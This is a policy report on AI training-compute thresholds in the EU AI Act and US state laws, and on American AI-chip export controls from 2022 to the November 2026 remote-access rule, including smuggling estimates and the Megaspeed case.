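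A cluster of 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation performs 10^25 FLOP in about three days. A developer that waited until then and took the full two weeks to notify the Commission would have reached almost 6 × 10^25 before telling anyone. The Commission expects earlier notice because training a large model "takes considerable planning", according to its guidelines, as quoted in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Erben and colleagues recommend a first notice when the developer has decided how many chips to use, typically three to four weeks before training, with further details later because there is no model to test at the time of the first notice.

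### What counts toward 10^25

The Act refers to "cumulative" compute, and one of its recitals (the explanatory notes at the start of the law) includes compute used before release to make the model more capable. Erben and colleagues would count all computation that directly contributes to changing the model's parameters. The details of this count can move a model across the threshold.

DeepSeek's V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual formula, six times parameters times tokens, gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if only the active parameters are counted, well below the European threshold, and 6 × 10^25 if all of them are, well above it. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the active parameters, because the chips do no computation with the others for that token.

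Synthetic data, which is training text written by another model, is harder to classify. Erben and colleagues would exclude the computation used to produce it, since it does not directly change the new model's parameters and an auditor could hardly tell which model wrote the text. But the recital lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. Erben and colleagues also suggest that a developer who merges ten models trained with 10^25 FLOP each should report 10^25, the figure for the largest model, rather than the total of 10^26. They admit that this could conceal some computation.

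Companies prefer estimates based on hardware because these reveal less about the model's design. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, some piece of hardware fails about every 30 minutes, so a regulator could hardly ask for complete records and would accept averages for the whole cluster. Estimates from hardware and from parameters usually agree to within a factor of two. That is accurate enough to show that Grok 4, at 50 times the threshold, is above it, but not to show which side a model estimated at 7 × 10^24 FLOP is on.

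### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for new general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

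The Commission has begun by requesting information. In late August it asked more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, about safety and security, according to the Arabic-language news site Arab48. In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, including how many there had been and where the EU was affected. Such requests do not mean that a company has broken the law.

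*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported complaints in October that enforcement was slow and short of resources. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), signatories pointed out more specifically that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including claims about compute. The Commission is like a nuclear inspector who can read an operator's books but has no good way to measure the stock of material, because it can read developers' records but has no good way to measure their compute.

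### Will the EU raise its threshold?

The text of the Act on ai-act-law.eu requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. The Commission can do this through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, without reopening the whole law.

In July 2025, France and Germany were already pushing for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who often warns about the technology's dangers, also supported a revision. Erben and colleagues recommended 10^26, because the lower threshold covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk.

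An internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). As of April, however, the Commission had not committed to a change, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). The Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act in July, postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. The threshold was still 10^25 in September, and the Commission had apparently announced no change by late November.

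EU negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023. If the compute used to train leading models has grown fivefold a year since then, it had increased about 70-fold by the time the power to fine took effect.

### The American thresholds

Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations and a lower one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos knew of no model above 10^26 (*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, 2025). President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025), so the main federal threshold lapsed before any publicly known model crossed it.

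States have since taken over, and they add a test based on money:

| Rule | Training compute | Money test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | None | In force, with fines since August 2026 |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | None | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26, or 3 × 10^25 to fine-tune a covered model | Training cost above $100 million, or fine-tuning cost above $10 million | Vetoed in September 2024 |
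| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Annual revenue above $500 million for the fuller duties | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Annual revenue above $500 million for the fuller duties | Takes effect in January 2027 |

SB 53 and the RAISE Act base their thresholds on both compute and revenue, while the vetoed SB 1047 used compute and its cost. New York's legislature originally used compute cost in the RAISE Act too, but the state later aligned the law with California's. Under SB 53, any developer above 10^26 FLOP must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. Only developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and they face fines of up to $1 million per violation.

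A revenue test exempts universities and small companies, and it doesn't go out of date when chips improve. But it also exempts a start-up that has raised billions of dollars, trained a leading model and not yet sold anything. Such a company could be as dangerous as a profitable one and have less experience with security.

### How many models will the thresholds cover?

A regulator who has to read notices and check evaluations needs to know how many to expect. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, published a forecast in April 2025:

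| Threshold | Known models in April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

The forecast starts with the total compute available for AI work. One estimate of its growth is 3.4-fold a year, and another, based on the history of training compute, is 6.3-fold. The forecast gives the first estimate three times the weight of the second, for a growth rate of about 4.1-fold a year. It then assumes that 40% of this compute will go into training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the following two years.

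Kumar and Manning then divided that compute among models of different sizes. In data from 2017 to 2023, each tenfold range of model sizes received 8 to 13 times as much compute in total as the range below it. In 2023, about 90% of training compute went into models within a factor of ten of the largest. Because each model in a higher range also uses about ten times as much compute, every range contains roughly the same number of models. Finally, they assumed that the largest training run takes between 5% and 50% of each year's training compute, using narrower percentage ranges for later years.

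This pattern explains why a fixed threshold covers more and more models. As the largest training runs grow, the range of sizes above the threshold widens. If a threshold instead covered only models trained with at least a tenth of the largest run's compute, the median forecast would stay at 14 to 16 new models a year.

Counts are compatible with the forecast but cover too short a period to test it. Pistillo and Villalobos found around 20 models above 10^25 in December 2024, ten fewer than the April count, though some of the increase may come from older models that the database added late. If ten more appeared every four months, the total would reach about 140 by the end of 2028, which is within the forecast interval. In April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 in the coming months, which is also compatible with the forecast.

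The forecast may assume too much growth in compute. It uses a rate of 4.1-fold a year, which gives 69 times as much compute after three years. The world's installed stock of AI chips tripled in 2025, and growth at that rate would give 27 times as much. On the other hand, the forecast misses obscure models because it relies on a database of notable ones. The number of models the EU must supervise will also differ from the forecast, because some Chinese developers may never offer theirs in Europe.

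### Does compute track risk?

Lennart Heim, one of Erben's co-authors, and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (2024). They see compute as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely, not as a measure of how dangerous those models are. Erben and colleagues take a similar view and would set the threshold to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, and outsiders can check it without seeing the model's design. Large amounts of compute are also expensive, so the duties fall mostly on companies that can afford them.

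In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued against relying on such thresholds. As Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) describes her argument, more training compute does not reliably mean more risk, and the relationship between the two changes over time. Thresholds also ignore improvements made after training, such as better ways of using a model. Governor Gavin Newsom made a related point when he vetoed SB 1047, asking whether the law should be based on cost and computation or on a system's actual risks.

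The evidence supports both sides because they are addressing different questions. Compute predicts a model's average error well but, as Erben and colleagues acknowledge, predicts its performance on an individual task poorly. Governments often worry about individual tasks, such as finding a flaw in a bank's software.

If a compute threshold catches a harmless model, the developer does some unnecessary testing and can ask the Commission for an exemption. But a dangerous model below the threshold might not be examined until something goes wrong, so Hooker's objection matters more for models below the threshold than for those above it. The Commission can at least designate such a model, and its scientific panel of 60 experts can alert it to the danger. SB 53 has no comparable procedure, so her objection applies more strongly to that law.

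Heim and Koessler are right that governments need a quick way to choose which models to examine, and compute is the easiest measure to obtain before training. The Brussels think tank CERRE (2025) objects that relying on one number departs from the principle that laws should be neutral between technologies. A study for the Commission's research service proposes adding the number of users as a criterion, according to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*. This would be easy to apply because companies already track users, but it would do little to identify a dangerous model with few users.

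### Fine-tuning, reuse and inference

Pistillo and Villalobos examine ways to make a model more capable without a matching increase in the compute that the law counts. Developers use most of these methods for ordinary commercial reasons, so a regulator cannot treat their use as evidence of cheating.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually for a particular purpose. In three families of models examined in one paper, fine-tuning took less than 10% of the original training compute. The paper reports a measurable general improvement of about 2% when fine-tuning reaches 14.4% of the original compute, and so recommends counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15%. SB 53 goes further and includes the developer's fine-tuning and later modifications in the total.

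Under a separate EU rule, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes responsible as a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that the guidelines offer substitutes if the company cannot find out or estimate that figure. For a model with systemic risk, the substitute is a third of 10^25, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. According to Pinsent Masons, the AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, drafted the rule on the assumption that no existing modification was large enough to trigger the systemic-risk duties.

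The one-third rule becomes more lenient as models grow. A third of the compute used for Llama 3.1 405B is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the AI Act's threshold for a new model. For Grok 4, it would be about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP. A company could therefore use more than 10^26 FLOP to modify a model of that size without becoming its provider, even if a small part of that compute gave the model a dangerous skill.

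Developers can also distil a new model from the output of an existing "teacher" model, which takes much less compute than ordinary training. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that regulators assume a saving of up to tenfold. A distilled model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP would then count as up to 2 × 10^25 and cross the European threshold. Erben and colleagues would add only the computation that the teacher performs, a much smaller correction that is easier to measure. The tenfold rule is closer to the purpose of the law but could overstate the abilities of many small models.

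A developer can also enlarge an existing model and continue training it, which saves 20% to 76% of the compute compared with training from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos want regulators to add the saving back. With a 50% saving, for example, a model that took 6 × 10^24 FLOP would count as 1.2 × 10^25.

The AI Act's threshold and the revoked federal one both ignore inference compute. This is the largest gap, because a model that computes for longer before answering can make up for less training. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute can replace about 99% of the training compute. In Ansari's example, an ability that would normally take 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 with enough inference compute.

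Making up for less training with more inference takes a lot of compute when a product is popular. Suppose an ordinary answer takes 2 × 10^14 FLOP and a much more thorough one takes 1,000 times as much. After about 500 million thorough answers, the extra inference would use up the 10^26 FLOP saved in training. A company with a popular chatbot would reach that number quickly, but a group of hackers might need only a few thousand answers and would still use much less compute overall.

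Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators count inference compute toward thresholds, but this is much harder than counting fine-tuning compute. Developers don't know in advance how much compute their customers will use, and the same model may be harmless with a little and dangerous with a lot. Ansari instead examines twenty ways to monitor or restrict models while they run. Fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use, but none works well enough against a state that runs the model itself. Training thresholds remain useful for finding models worth testing, and the tests should let those models use plenty of inference compute.

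### How heavy is the burden?

Companies can calculate their training compute at almost no cost, because any company that spends this much on chips already tracks how it uses them. Testing and security cost more. Performing 10^25 FLOP in 90 days takes about 3,250 H100s, worth around $85 million at the 2025 price, so the companies involved are not small. But if chip performance per dollar keeps rising by 49% a year, the hardware for such a run will cost about $26 million in 2028. The French and German concern about smaller companies will therefore become more serious if the threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP.

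The AI Act lets developers release a model without prior permission, whereas exporters of fast computers in the 1990s needed a licence. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice, whose signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show compliance another way. During the first year, the AI Office treated signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out all their commitments.

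Anthropic's Claude Mythos shows how hard it is to attribute a delay to the law. Anthropic restricted the model to selected partners, which Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* describes as exactly the kind of measure that the guidance on systemic risk suggests. But Anthropic said it wanted to reduce misuse and give cyber defenders time to prepare, so it might well have done the same without the AI Act.

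Erben and colleagues write that developers rarely publish their compute figures, and that those who do often leave out how they got them. They found that only DeepSeek, among the makers of early reasoning models, had shared details about its training. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* notes that figures for proprietary models are estimates. The AI Act does little to change this, since developers report their compute to the Commission and have to publish only a summary of their training data.

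As a result, outsiders can't tell whether developers have filed a notice for every model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues suggest protecting whistleblowers and investigating models that perform unusually well for the compute their developers report. The second check would catch only large underreporting. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, an honest developer whose methods are a year ahead of its competitors' looks the same as one that has reported a sixth of its real compute.

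## Export controls on AI chips from 2022 to 2026

Laws based on training compute depend on what developers report about chips they already have. American export controls apply earlier, when someone ships a chip or, since November 2026, rents out its computing power abroad. These controls also depend on a number, but officials can check it against the chip's datasheet.

### How the rules rate a chip

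BIS rates chips by total processing performance (TPP). National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives the formula in words:

TPP = 2 × peak multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions × bit length

A multiply-accumulate operation is one multiplication and one addition, hence the 2. Chip makers usually count the two separately, so in practice one multiplies the listed speed, without sparsity, by the length of the numbers in bits. The H100's 8-bit and 16-bit speeds give the same rating:

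1,979 × 8 = 15,832

989.5 × 16 = 15,832

Because the formula includes the bit length, a manufacturer cannot lower the rating by quoting the speed for longer numbers.

The first rule, issued in October 2022, covered a chip only if it had a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100, with a TPP of 4,992 and a link speed of exactly 600 gigabytes per second, met both conditions. Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800 for China, with links limited to 400 gigabytes per second. The H800's TPP was more than three times the threshold, but Nvidia could sell it there without a licence because its links were slower.

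Link speed had seemed a sensible test because thousands of chips that train one model must exchange data constantly. But engineers can divide the work so that the chips exchange less, as DeepSeek did when it trained V3 on H800s. In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test and added performance density, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes. This is the TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. For the H100 it is:

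15,832 ÷ 814 ≈ 19.4

Since 2023 a chip has needed a licence if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. For somewhat weaker chips, the seller has to notify BIS first. The density test stops manufacturers from avoiding the 4,800 limit by making smaller chips. A quarter of an H100 would have a TPP of 3,958, and a buyer could link four of them together, but each would still need a licence because its density would be 19.4.

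Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fell just outside even this weaker category. Its TPP was 2,368, and the category began at 2,400 for a chip of its density. It had only 15% of the H100's TPP, but its memory was faster, and memory speed matters a great deal when a trained model answers questions. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 and for any other chip with the same memory speed or link speed. BIS had dropped link speed from the controls 18 months earlier.

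The TPP limit of 4,800 has not changed since 2022. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) notes that the November 2026 rule also did not change the technical limits for chips. Nvidia's best chips now reach a TPP of about 36,000 for the B200 and 54,000 for the B300, which is eleven times the limit. The MTOPS limits of the 1990s had to rise because ordinary office computers kept exceeding them. Few people outside data centres need an AI chip this fast, so the American government can keep the limit at 4,800 even as it falls further below what American companies can buy each year.

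### Frequent changes of policy

| Date | Decision | Months since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | Licences for chips with high TPP and fast links | – |
| 17 October 2023 | Link speed dropped, performance density added | 12 |
| 5 December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory | 14 |
| 13 January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | 1 |
| April 2025 | Licence required for the H20 | 3 |
| May 2025 | BIS says it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule | 1 |
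| July 2025 | Nvidia says it will get H20 licences | 2 |
| 15 January 2026 | Chips up to about the H200's level considered case by case | 6 |
| 16 November 2026 | Limits on remote access | 10 |

The 2022 rule also covered supercomputers and chipmaking equipment, according to STR Trade's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*. In 2023 BIS extended the licence requirement to 43 countries because Chinese buyers were getting chips through intermediaries.

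The AI Diffusion Rule would have limited chip exports by country. Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) explains that 18 allies could have bought as many chips as they liked, while BIS would normally have refused sales to China and other countries under US arms embargoes. Every other country would have received a default allocation of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, and could have doubled it by making security commitments to the United States. Individual buyers could also have imported up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025).

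Fifty thousand H100s were about 0.7% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2024 and 0.25% a year later, so the allocation would have needed frequent revision.

Companies were supposed to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule from 15 May 2025, but BIS announced that month that it would not enforce the rule and did not say what would replace it. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) adds that BIS warned at the same time that anyone using Huawei's Ascend chips risked breaking American rules, and that suppliers should be suspicious of data centres that trained models for Chinese companies. The withdrawal caused confusion about older rules. In May 2026 BIS had to confirm that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies still needed licences under the 2023 rule, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend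 to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

The sudden H20 decision led Nvidia to write off $4.5 billion of inventory because it had no other buyers for the chip and no grace period to sell it, according to Observer's *Nvidia Posts Record Revenue But Faces $4.5B Hit from China Chip Ban* (2025). By July Nvidia was saying that the government had promised it licences after all, according to Liberal.gr's *Ο CEO της Nvidia πούλησε μετοχές άνω των $50 εκατ*, which cited CNBC.

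In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed its export controls further with *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which replaced a presumption of denial for certain sales to China with case-by-case review. The new policy covered chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below a set limit. Nvidia's H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 but more and faster memory, qualified easily. AMD's MI325X qualified narrowly, with a TPP of 20,919.

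Under the text in the Federal Register, a seller may ship to China at most half as many of each product as it ships to American customers. The buyer in China must also screen out unauthorised remote users. As American companies move on to newer chips and buy fewer H200s, the number permitted for China will grow more slowly. So far the limit has hardly mattered, because the Chinese government has in effect blocked H200 imports.

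### The remote access rule

The 2023 rule required a licence for chips "for an entity" based in China but did not mention renting, so Chinese companies could rent chips abroad. As sales to China fell, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips, according to National Law Review.

BIS filed a rule against this on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports. It is an interim final rule, which means that it applies while the public can still comment, in this case until 19 January 2027. A company that wants to sell advanced chips to a foreign data centre now has to do the following:

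1. It obtains the data centre's records of its checks on customers, including who directly or indirectly owns them.
2. It finds out how much computing power the data centre provides, or will provide, to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.
3. If the total is above 12,000,000 TPP, it applies for a licence, and BIS decides case by case.
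4. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew about the forbidden use, unless the seller can resolve the doubt first.
5. If it makes the sale without a licence, it warns the buyer that a later change of use may require one.

Twelve million TPP equals 758 H100s, 334 B200s or 223 B300s. The AI Diffusion Rule allowed more than twice that amount without a licence, but the limit applied to one customer's imports in a year, not to the computing power a data centre rented out.

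The limit applies to the combined capacity of "linked data centres", meaning sites that share work as a single system, even if only an ordinary digital connection joins them. An operator therefore cannot avoid the limit by putting 700 H100s in each of two connected buildings. But a Chinese company could apparently still rent 700 from each of twenty unconnected data centres with separate operators. It would have trouble training one large model that way, but it could run copies of a finished model at all of them.

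The customer checks extend beyond direct customers because the limit also covers a customer from outside China who trains a model for a Chinese company, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). A data centre operator needs permission to start providing such access with chips it already owns, even if it didn't import them. Operators that were already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

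Any sale of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now also needs a licence, whatever the chips are for, because American officials think buyers there are more likely to pass them on. Recipients with American headquarters are exempt if the supplier sends the Bureau of Industry and Security a monthly report. According to National Law Review (2026), the report must list each transaction's parties and their parent companies, the product, its total processing performance, the quantity and the destination. According to Holland & Knight, sales to the United Arab Emirates also need licences unless they involve only approved companies.

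The rule formally ends the AI Diffusion Rule, including its country groups and controls on model weights. It also makes it harder for Chinese companies to have their own designs made abroad. A foundry must now treat more chips as controlled data-centre chips unless BIS has approved or authorised the designer. The rule also affects some friendly countries. Israeli designers, for example, cannot qualify as "authorised", so those without prior approval face immediate disruption.

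A data centre can exceed the limit if it serves only "commercial recommender systems", such as software that suggests products in an online shop, and the exporter files a report. The rule also doesn't apply inside the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported. The rule would therefore bar a Chinese company from renting 1,000 H100s in Johor but not in Virginia.

### How much computation stays below the limit

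At 40% utilisation, 758 H100s perform about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days and 9.5 × 10^24 in a year. They could finish a training run the size of DeepSeek's V3 (3.3 × 10^24 FLOP) in just over four months, but would need more than a year to reach the European Union's 10^25 FLOP threshold. The largest known data centre has about 2,000 times as much computing power.

That ratio will grow as American companies build larger sites, which suits a government that wants to stay ahead. But if the government wants to keep a particular dangerous capability away from China, the limit will become less effective. With algorithms improving sixfold a year, two years from now the same 758 H100s could do in a year what would take about 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP with today's methods. BIS would then have to lower the limit to about 21 H100s to keep it equally strict.

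### Can BIS regulate rented computing power?

WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS has the legal authority to impose these restrictions. BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was not subject to export rules, since the provider sent no goods, software or technology to the customer. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it explicit powers over cloud access. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law.

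BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule already covered rentals in which a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power. It advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Holland & Knight notes that BIS says in the explanation accompanying the new rule that the old rule always had the wider meaning. If a company challenges this claim in court, BIS will find it hard to reconcile with its earlier advice.

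BIS announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

The new rule came days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive amid scrutiny of his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company suspected of diverting chips to China. Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had criticised the Commerce Department, to which BIS belongs, for acting too slowly against Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed to protect relations with China. According to VOA's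 *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, Rush Doshi, a former White House official, wrote on X that the Huang controversy had driven the rule.

Disagreement inside the government delayed the remote-access rule more than the technology did. Officials had long known about remote access, yet 37 months passed between the 2023 rule and the November 2026 rule, long enough for the training compute of leading models to grow about 140-fold at the recent rate. Writing a rule does not take that long, and the January 2025 and November 2026 rules both took effect quickly once the government had decided what it wanted.

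### Reactions in Washington and Beijing

John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule. Some senators want to go further. Their bills would let Congress review licences for chip sales to China, have the Commerce Department track chips, and press the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on chipmaking equipment. The Democrats won both chambers in November, and GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* predicts further controls in the annual defence bill.

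China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures the day after the announcement, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). China had an obvious way to retaliate, because its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later that month, as NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* noted. But when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, chips did not appear in the Chinese account of their talks.

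CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Trump also suggested in a television interview that Nvidia could sell its Blackwell chips, such as the B200, to China in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced. That would replace a fixed limit on chip performance with a fixed delay, which would adjust automatically as chips improve. The choice between two years and three would matter a good deal because training compute is growing fivefold a year. Buyers could also compensate for the delay by ordering more of the older chips.

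### Megaspeed

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity while looking for diverted chips. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to the company, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no-sell" list the following month, according to Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*.

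On 23 November 2026 the department added Megaspeed and six companies linked to it to the Entity List, a blacklist of buyers that need a licence and will probably not get one. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that these were the first additions to the list since October 2025. The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with American export controls. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on the day of the listing.

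Chris McGuire, a former White House official who worked on export controls, doubts that the US blacklisting of Megaspeed will do much. The listing lacks "Footnote 4", which would extend it to foreign-made goods that use American technology, and TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. But Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* says a separate worldwide rule already covers the most advanced chips. If that is right, the gap affects only weaker chips, and the listing still makes refusal of an export license much more likely.

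The Megaspeed case took about two years to get from an inquiry to a listing, whatever investigators conclude about the company. The world's stock of AI computing power grew roughly eightfold in that time. Nvidia's own list took one month, so a supplier can act much faster than the government once it has a reason to.

BIS has very few people for this work. In 2025, according to CNAS, it had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. That helps explain why the new rule makes chip sellers collect evidence about data centres and their customers. The sellers know these customers better than BIS does, but they earn money from every sale they approve.

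### How many chips reach China anyway?

CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its central figure. The range is wide because researchers have to infer the total from court cases, sellers' offers and trade data.

Multiplying ChinaTalk's total for China's computing power by the Institute for Progress's shares gives roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents from remote access and 560,000 from smuggling. These figures are approximate because the two groups may define the total differently. A little under half of China's computing power appears to have come from hardware that its companies could not have bought openly. The controls still had a large effect, since China's share of the world total was small even with these sources included.

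Chinese factories produce much less. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Even if each had equalled an H100, they would have amounted to about 1.5% of the roughly 13.5 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide in 2025. This fits the 1% to 2% of American output that David Feith cited for 2026. Kessler had a reason to give a low number, since it made the controls look successful, but Chinese developers' complaints about shortages also suggest that output is low.

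### Do the controls buy time or speed up substitution?

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang called the controls "a failure" in May 2025. Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen from almost 95% to 50% in about four years, and he said the controls had given local companies "the spirit, the energy and the government support" to develop faster, according to Shine's *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a 'failure'*. His view may be biased because Nvidia loses money from the controls, but it could still be correct.

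But Nvidia's falling market share in China is weak evidence that the controls strengthened Chinese chipmakers, because a ban on selling its best chips there will reduce its share even if Chinese manufacturers do not improve at all. China had also begun subsidising its chip industry on a large scale in 2014, eight years before the first controls. The controls did give Huawei customers who would have preferred Nvidia, and a manufacturer learns from having customers. Huang is therefore probably right that the controls increased China's effort to make its own chips, but most of the ambition to do so existed before them.

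The American government has since reversed course twice, which partly tests the claim that selling chips to China keeps it dependent. When the United States approved the H200, Beijing kept it out to protect its own manufacturers, whereas the claim predicts a weaker push for domestic chips. GZERO Media similarly notes that China wants American chips badly enough to smuggle them and still invests heavily in replacements. Huang could reply that the damage was already done, because a country that lost access to the H100, then the H800 and then the H20 has little reason to rely on the next offer. The episode is therefore good evidence that renewed sales would not restore China's dependence, but it cannot show how China would have behaved without the controls.

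The volume of Chinese production is a better test than market share. If American supply keeps growing 2.5-fold a year and Huawei's grows fivefold, Huawei's output will double each year relative to the American total, and will rise from 1% or 2% of that total to equality in five and a half to seven years. At fourfold growth, it would take eight to ten years. Either timeline is compatible with the controls buying time. If Huawei's output instead grew tenfold a year, it would catch up in about three years, and Huang's argument would look much stronger.

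A ban on finished chips creates demand for Chinese ones, but limits on lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory make it harder for Chinese chipmakers to meet that demand. Chinese companies could buy the memory from abroad until December 2024, and CXMT, their domestic supplier, still has trouble making it. If a government restricted chips but allowed free sales of the equipment to make them, Chinese chips would replace the foreign ones, as Huang describes, and the ban would gain it little time.

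The lag between American and Chinese models gives a rough idea of how long the controls have delayed China. The United States has nearly five times as much AI computing power as China, and training compute grows fivefold a year, so China would be almost a year behind if capability depended only on compute. The estimated lag is six to nine months, which suggests that Chinese developers make up some of the difference through efficient methods and by learning from American models.

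The same reasoning gives an estimate for the new rule. If it removed all remote access, China would keep three-quarters of its computing power, and the gap would grow by:

ln(1 ÷ 0.75) ÷ ln 5 ≈ 0.18 years

This is about two months. Ending smuggling as well would bring the total to about four and a half months. The effect could vary widely between companies, because some rent more abroad than others. A developer that trains its best models in Malaysia could lose most of its capacity at once, while one that trains at home on older Nvidia chips might hardly notice.

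## Verifying where chips are and what they do

The remote access rule of November 2026 relies on records that data centres give to the companies selling them chips, and BIS has too few officers to check many of those records against the machines. A thorough check would trace a chip's production, sale and location, the data centre that houses it and the work it does. A gap at one stage weakens the later ones, because nobody can confirm a chip's location without knowing that the chip exists.

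### From the factory to the owner

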